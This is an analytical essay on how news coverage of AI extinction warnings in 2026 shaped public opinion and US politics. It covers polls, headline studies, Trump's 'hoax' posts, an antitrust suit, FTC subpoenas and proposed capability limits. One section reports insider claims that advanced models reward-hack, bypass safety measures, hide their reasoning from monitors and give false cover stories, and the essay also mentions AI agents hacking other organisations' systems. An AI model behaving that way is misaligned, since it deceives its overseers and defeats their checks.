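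Whether attention to present harms fell also depends on how one counts it. In the sample of free news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, the number of AI articles rose from 132 to 842 a month after ChatGPT's launch. Suppose the share about present harms had fallen from 50 to 40 percent over the same period. A critic could object to that decline, but a defender could reply that the number of such articles had grown about fivefold, from 66 to 337 a month.

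Article counts show no general decline in coverage of other AI harms. Economic harm still appeared in far more articles than existential risk did from 2022 to 2024. Bias may be an exception, since it had become a minor topic in CARMA's count by early 2026. But there is little reason to think extinction in particular displaced it.

Public concern about present harms has also persisted through three years of extinction warnings. In March 2026, YouGov found that 84 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy, compared with 41 percent who feared that a technology would end the human race. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked adults in June about AI's negative effects, 81 percent said AI made it hard to tell whether information was fake, and 77 percent mentioned the use of personal data without consent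 (ONS, 2026).

This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT, so concern about present harms might otherwise have grown even faster. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that warnings about extinction made people ignore present harms, but the warnings may still have diverted some time or money from addressing them.

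### Why do frightening headlines attract readers?

News organisations have a commercial reason to publish bad news, because people are more likely to click on it. The best evidence comes from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same story on different visitors and kept the most successful one. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues published an analysis of about 105,000 of these headlines. Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the story.

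"Negativity drives online news consumption" reports that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. This effect is small. The headlines received about 5.7 million clicks from 370 million displays, or 15,400 clicks per million displays, and one more negative word would add about 350. That helps a website that publishes thousands of stories, but it can't explain why Coxon's post spread so much further than Mrinank Sharma's.

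Fear may not attract readers, either. Robertson's team found that words associated with sadness slightly increased clicks, whereas words associated with fear slightly reduced them. Upworthy specialised in uplifting and emotional stories, so its readers may have reacted differently from people who follow AI news.

A common explanation for the appeal of bad news is that missing a threat usually does more harm than missing an opportunity. In 2019, Stuart Soroka and colleagues looked for a physical sign of this appeal by measuring the sweat of more than 1,000 people in 17 countries as they watched television news. Negative stories produced the stronger reaction on average, but people varied greatly, and many did not react this way. An editor who assumes that everybody prefers bad news will therefore misjudge a large part of the audience.

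Alarming coverage might also change how people use AI. *The guarded engagement loop* (Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref, 2026) proposes that someone who has heard a lot about AI's risks will tell a chatbot less and give up after one poor answer. The chatbot then gives worse answers because it has less information, and the user takes them as proof that AI is unreliable. Nobody has yet tested this theory as a whole. It is also mainly about concerns such as privacy and professional reputation, whereas fear of future extinction gives people no obvious reason to withhold details from a chatbot now.

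### What did polls find before and after September 2026?

Polls taken in the weeks after Coxon's resignation found the public worried about AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans feared AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

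That 73 percent is hard to compare with older figures because the questions were worded differently. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November, the figure was 43 percent. A threat to survival that "potentially" exists is easier to worry about than the end of the human race. British answers also suggest that wording may matter a lot. In December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned, YouGov found that 75 percent of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

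Comparisons between similar questions show less change.

| Question to Americans | Before Coxon's resignation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing or advancing too fast? | 63% yes (Pew, February 2026); 71% yes (YouGov, May 2026) | 64% yes (AP-NORC, late September 2026) |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | About the same (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53% more harm (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |

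The first row compares three pollsters, including YouGov (2026), which supplied the May figure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) give almost the same figure, but Pew recorded 16 percent of people as "not sure". Leaving them out would raise Pew's figure to 75 percent, well above AP-NORC's. The differences between pollsters are large enough to hide a modest rise or fall in opinion.

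The Quinnipiac University Poll's own comparison is more reliable because the same pollster asked in both months. In March it had already described Americans' views of AI as souring, and in September it called the balance of expected harm and good "little changed". But the question was about daily life, so a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported in September 2026 that 61 percent of liberals were concerned about this, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the figure for conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. If both groups heard the same warnings, exposure alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals and conservatives may have read different news, or trusted the people in it to different degrees.

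There is a similar gap in views about the speed of AI development. In late May and early June, YouGov found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought so. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, but some of the difference could again come from comparing two different pollsters.

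Some pollsters did see a recent rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a survey from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same series of warnings. Even a rise between two identical polls would not show that coverage caused it, for several reasons:

- **Other events.** AI models had broken into companies' systems that summer, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. As Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, pointed out, company leaders were calling for a slowdown and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections.
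- **An earlier trend.** In June 2025 YouGov had already found Americans increasingly likely to expect AI to harm society. Some of the later rise could be the same trend continuing.
- **Reverse causation.** Editors may publish more about a danger because their readers are already worried about it.

A better study would question the same people before and after a burst of coverage and compare those who followed it with those who did not. Suppose concern rose from 50 to 60 percent among followers and from 40 to 47 percent among everyone else. If both groups would otherwise have changed equally, the coverage accounts for 10 − 7 = 3 points, although a newspaper could truthfully report a 10-point jump among followers. The assumption of equal change is weak, because people who follow AI news may also react more strongly to a hacking incident. Random assignment avoids this problem, so Hoes and Gilardi's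 experiments are better evidence of cause than any of these polls, despite using only five headlines.

### Does talk of extinction move people to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that catastrophe coverage usually leaves people worried about extinction but doing nothing about it. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, accept that AI could cause extinction, and want the public to demand regulation. They think campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

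Their psychological argument has three parts. People tend to push away reminders of their own death, so a bold warning may catch their attention and then make them defensive. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a forecast of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and an AI takeover is hard to relate to because nobody has experienced one.

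The team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about extinction ranked last.

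This method gives a clear ranking but can't show how persuasive any message is. A simple score would be

(times chosen as most persuasive − times chosen as least persuasive) / times shown

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages must add up to zero. Some scores would be negative even if every message got people to contact their representatives. The participants also only said what would move them to act, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

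The paper's abstract calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which is a slight overstatement, because extinction came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The team's focus groups also complicate the case for talking about jobs, because people who worried about losing work rarely saw it as a political problem and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

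Events in September 2026 count against part of this argument. The team noted that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the Statement on AI Risk and the UK summit. But the response to Coxon's warning showed that extinction can attract enormous attention. Most people did not dismiss the danger afterwards, either. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

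But the paper is about getting people to act, and agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Americans also had no obvious way to vote on their concern. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

The episode also fits the team's explanation of when warnings work. The obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion although most viewers had never experienced anything like it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The hacking of Hugging Face may have given people a similar reference point for Coxon's warning.

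Even that month, people still worried about more familiar dangers. In a Quinnipiac University poll that made people choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm autonomously. In AP-NORC's poll, roughly eight in ten people said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running "up and down I-35" day and night, whereas Coxon could not describe extinction as concretely when CNN asked him how it would happen.

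## How has the coverage changed the politics of AI safety?

News coverage in September 2026 pushed American politicians to say whether they thought AI could kill everyone. For about six days, their answers did not divide by party. Then President Trump called the fear a hoax, and most Republicans sided with him. A lawsuit, talks with China, subpoenas and company proposals followed, but none of these was a new law limiting advanced AI. Coverage was only one of several causes. AI models had been breaking into other organisations' systems since May, voters were angry about data centres, an election was approaching and the United States was competing with China.

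### How an issue becomes political

Allaham and colleagues, citing the political scientists De Wilde and Schattschneider, say an issue becomes politicised when people take opposed positions on it, the media cover it heavily, and the public considers it relevant. Some researchers replace the last condition with new groups joining the argument. Allaham and colleagues thought AI in general was receiving heavy coverage by 2025, but nobody had studied whether the argument about its risks had become politicised.

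The public was already interested before Coxon resigned, since most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Heavy coverage of extinction followed. On Sunday 13 September, Coxon appeared on the political programme *This Week*, and ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) wrongly introduced him as a former safety researcher. Two days later, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), published in Time, described an industry struggling "to turn warnings into action".

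The missing condition was a clear disagreement between politicians. Experts disagreed about whether AI might cause human extinction, and the administration had fought Anthropic over military AI, but neither party had a settled position on the extinction risk.

### Six days without a party line

On 4 September, four days before Coxon resigned, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that politicians were focused on other things. The night before, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessors. That day Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. The Senate was in recess until 14 September.

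A week later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported in Axios that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

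The American proposals ranged from a new committee to a ban. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to build a "kill switch" into every AI system, but Moran also warned that "we need AI to flourish". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

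"Panic" describes what members said better than what Congress did. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027, if they won a majority. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong. The member still supported a select committee, because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI.

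The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. Even if that is right, sponsoring a bill is an early step, and most earlier AI bills got no further. *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations* (Gioino, 2026) traced the failures back to 2017. In 2023, for example, Sam Altman asked senators to create an agency to license the most powerful systems. The Senate's leaders then held nine closed forums, where 44 of the 108 attendees came from industry, and published a policy roadmap that led to no bill. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the largest developers to share safety test results with the government, but it lasted only 14 months.

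### The "Hoax Buster"

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay that urged AI companies to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Trump, who was in Ireland, called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force, and on Monday he published six posts about AI on Truth Social. RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026), an AFP report, quotes several of them. Trump wrote that he was "breaking another Hoax", the idea that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into cities. He called this "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or "the Global Warming Scam". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers".

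The Statement on AI Risk had left out a cause and a specific remedy, but Trump's posts included all four elements of a frame in Entman's definition. Trump warned that fear could make the United States lose its lead over China, blamed a conspiracy, condemned the conspirators as traitors, and offered himself as the remedy. Marching robots are also easier to ridicule than Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

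Trump and his adviser David Sacks have made conflicting claims about how regulation would affect the AI companies that seek it. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump asking why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". In 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would help it by hurting smaller rivals.

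Sacks had since suggested another motive. Basu (2026) reported for Axios in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his *All-In* podcast co-hosts had called the alarm a possible "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the election and with competition from open-source AI. On the day of the posts, Trump phoned the podcast's Los Angeles conference during an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

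Vice President JD Vance and Speaker Johnson backed Trump, according to Stan, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Basu wrote that Trump had turned a complex debate into the "partisan grammar" of hoaxes and traitors. This supplied the missing condition for politicisation, since a Republican who repeated Cruz's "scary as hell" after 14 September would have been contradicting the president.

Conservative and liberal outlets both paid close attention to Trump's comparison of AI fears to climate change. In *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) presented "the climate change hoax" as fact, without putting the phrase in quotation marks. She also partly blamed journalists, referring to "scare tactics being used in reporting". When Trump repeated the comparison a week later, the liberal news site Raw Story cited NASA in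 *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) to refute his statement that the planet had been cooling. It did not check his statement about AI in the same way, and could not have, because nobody can measure what a future superintelligence would do.

The comparison is politically useful because it encourages people who distrust climate scientists to distrust AI researchers too, but it is poor evidence for or against the danger of AI. Scientists agree far more about global warming than AI researchers do about extinction, so someone who is sure that Trump is wrong about the climate can't infer that he is wrong about AI.

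Outlets on the right took different positions. UnHerd published a sympathetic review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, and in 2026 it ran Michael Lind's column *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, which compared warnings about AI with the alarm over Covid.

Some writers on the left also dismissed the warnings. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, saw a more immediate danger in the people building AI deciding how it is governed. Trump used his disbelief to defend the industry's growth, whereas Lennard and Stoller used theirs to attack its power, so a person's rejection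 of the catastrophe warnings is a poor guide to which laws they want.

Coxon seems to have tried to keep Republicans listening. Bode reports that he went on Fox News, said that Trump "could be a great person to make a deal" with China, and agreed that predictions of climate doom had been overplayed. Bode took this as a sign that Coxon was an unreliable narrator, but it may also have been a sensible way to address an audience whose president had just called the danger a hoax.

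### Would an agreement to slow down be illegal?

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind these products, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies agreed, mainly on 12 September, to develop AI more slowly than competition would otherwise have made them, which would give subscribers less for their money. They trace the start of the alleged coordination to the July letter, whose signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

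American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but a company can decide on its own to slow down, and the plaintiffs don't object to that. The case will probably depend partly on whether public expressions of support count as an agreement, since Altman and Musk could have endorsed Amodei's idea without promising to do anything.

The lawsuit also raises a problem for anyone who sees the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. A company can legally slow down on its own but has little reason to, and the law may forbid the agreement among companies that would make slowing down worthwhile.

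Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, raised an objection closer to Stoller's than to Trump's. He said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition.

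Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the plaintiffs suing to prevent a joint slowdown, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. He was using Coxon's most famous phrase less than two weeks after Coxon's post.

| | Main danger | Who is to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | The companies developing it | A pause and a ban |
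| Trump | Losing the race with China | Democrats, critics of data centres and executives such as Amodei | A strong president |
| Stoller | Companies that write their own rules | The companies | Rules made by somebody else |
| The plaintiffs | A private deal between rivals | Four AI companies | Competition, or regulation by the government |

### Subpoenas and summits

Trump soon softened his position a little. On 19 September he announced an AI task force and said he would appoint an "AI czar", though he gave few details. Two days later, in the same post in which he called the danger a hoax, he wrote that the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to".

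Trump then discussed AI twice with President Xi Jinping. After their September summit, the United States announced regular talks and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these would be, Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In September he had written that AI needed no guardrail except a good president.

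In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China said that AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

Chinese officials also framed the danger in more than one way. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and named Claude Mythos as a hacking threat. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in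 such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Chen's job is to look for foreign threats, so the two texts don't prove that the party changed its mind. There is also no sign that American news coverage prompted the essay.

In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, which covers unfair and deceptive business practices. It was therefore treating AI safety as a question of whether companies dealt honestly and fairly with their customers, which can be answered without settling the argument about extinction.

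### "Too powerful to ever release"

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published another warning from inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

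The article explained why employees were afraid, which most of the September coverage had not done. One reason was that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error from rewards, get better at earning the reward by cheating as they become more capable. This cheating can include bypassing safety measures. The other reason was that models can hide their reasoning, which researchers read as one way to monitor them. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes did this or produced a false "cover story".

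Outsiders can't check these claims, because the models are secret and the sources, unlike Coxon's colleagues, were anonymous. "Many employees" is also vague, and two dozen sources, some of whom worked outside the companies, can't show how common the fear is.

Axios said in one headline that employees "fear" the models are too unsafe to release, and in another that they were sounding the alarm about "models too powerful to ever release". The second headline leaves out the people who thought the problem was fixable. The "Why it matters" paragraph began with the possibility of the problem slowing the AI boom, so it presented growth to business readers as the first thing at stake.

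Other outlets retold the story within hours. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) illustrated it with a photograph of a march against AI extinction. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), from the celebrity news site TMZ, was calmer, using "worried" and "concerned" and reporting that "some" employees thought the models should never reach the public. TMZ's coverage also shows the argument spreading to new audiences, which some researchers count as a condition of politicisation.

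OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic questioned the focus on release, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The hacking of Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, because an unreleased model was responsible.

Six days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. They called their statement *People must remain in control of the future*, and The Next Web covered it under the headline *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Both titles are fair, but neither reflects the statement's second paragraph, which also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A headline about that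 sentence would have been just as accurate but given the opposite impression.

The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the words that actually came next in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing at random among four words. A lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

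On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could keep a model's perplexity just above the limit and use reinforcement learning to make it better at mathematics or hacking. If the employees who spoke to Axios are right about reinforcement learning, such a limit could encourage the kind of training they fear.

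Kaplan and OpenAI were discussing how to measure a limit, a much more technical question than whether AI will kill everyone. Their proposals would also require rivals to coordinate, which the September plaintiffs call illegal and Stoller objects to.

### What did the coverage cause?

The best evidence that Coxon's warning and its coverage mattered is the timing of the political response. In July, OpenAI disclosed the hacking and more than 1,100 employees signed their letter, but Lichtenberg found no comparable bipartisan response. Irwin still found Congress quiet on 4 September, but by 11 September dozens of members had taken a position. Data centres, the election and China can't explain such a fast shift, because none of them changed much that week. The Senate's return can't either, since Cruz and Sanders reacted during the recess.

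This comparison has two weaknesses. The German website hack and GPT-6 Astra became news only days before Coxon resigned, so some politicians may have been about to speak anyway. The comparison also can't separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of Coxon's posts, because Luna and others replied on X, where they could read the posts directly.

Politics also affects the coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, reviews earlier research that found coverage of generative AI rose sharply at major breakthroughs and during policy debates. Trump's posts followed this pattern, because they responded to the news and then gave journalists another week of stories.

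Some measures that reporters described as responses were already under way. Solender and Lichtenberg both listed Sanders and Casar's plan among the reactions to Coxon, but Irwin had reported it on 4 September. The coverage probably brought the bill more attention and may have hastened its introduction, but it didn't prompt the plan.

| Measure | Is it a new binding rule? | What came before Coxon's resignation |
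|---|---|---|
| Bill to ban superintelligence | No, a proposal | Sanders and Casar had announced it |
| Trump's task force and "AI czar" | No, an announcement | Nothing obvious |
| US–China talks and incident channel | No | Rivalry over AI and the summer's hacking incidents |
| FTC subpoenas | No, but the companies must respond under existing law | The inquiry began in the summer, probably earlier |
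| "Joint guardrails" | No, and neither side published details | The same rivalry and incidents |
| OpenAI's capability limits | No, a voluntary proposal | The July letter had asked for ways to pace development |

Data centres had more effect on what governments did. Lichtenberg reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, moved to pause or restrict them over the summer. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Johnson chose a data-centre bill for one of the last days before the election, which suggests he thought data centres were the complaint voters cared about.

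Coverage more clearly affected which politicians had to speak. The warnings gave Trump a reason to state his support for faster AI development six times in one day, though Basu describes him as having held that view from the start. Cruz, Vance, Hawley and Johnson also had to respond to a question that few voters had been asking them in August. The vocabulary changed too, with "kill us all" used in a courtroom dispute and "superintelligence" at a presidential summit.

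It is unclear whether politicising AI safety helps people who want stricter rules. Allaham and colleagues warn that politicised language about AI's risks could hinder regulation. Once a party treats the danger as a hoax, supporting a safety bill hurts its members politically. But for most of the decade that Gioino describes, AI safety had no party line, and Congress still passed little legislation on it. Politicians may need an opponent before they fight for a bill, but a divided Congress can fight for years without passing one.

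### Did anything change?

On 24 September, Bode rejected the claim that Coxon's rebellion would change everything, writing "Spoiler: nothing changed". He said that nobody had passed any AI regulation in the public interest or ever would, that no large company would be held accountable, and that nobody was really slowing down. He was writing 16 days after the resignation, which is too soon to judge any law, particularly with an election approaching. Later events are a fairer test of his predictions.

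He has been largely right about legislation so far. The September bills were proposals, the agreement with China has no published details, and the companies' limits are voluntary. The best evidence against his claim about accountability is the FTC's subpoenas, which can force companies to hand over documents. But a subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and this inquiry probably began before the coverage did.

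The evidence on whether AI companies are slowing down is mixed. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said its new requirements could slow releases. These are the companies' own accounts, and delaying a release doesn't stop research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Mills reports that progress in the strongest unreleased models had shocked researchers.

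In three months, a president went from rejecting all guardrails to discussing joint ones with China, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on their own technology, so "nothing changed" is too strong a description of the politics. Bode could reply that such statements mean little, especially when the people making them don't have to act.

Bode expects many new AI laws in 2027, but thinks they will protect the largest companies from competition. The House Democrats who spoke to Solender also named 2027 as the year to act. One of them, Greg Landsman of Ohio, thought the job would be "straightforward" because even the industry wanted regulation, which is Bode's reason for distrusting it.
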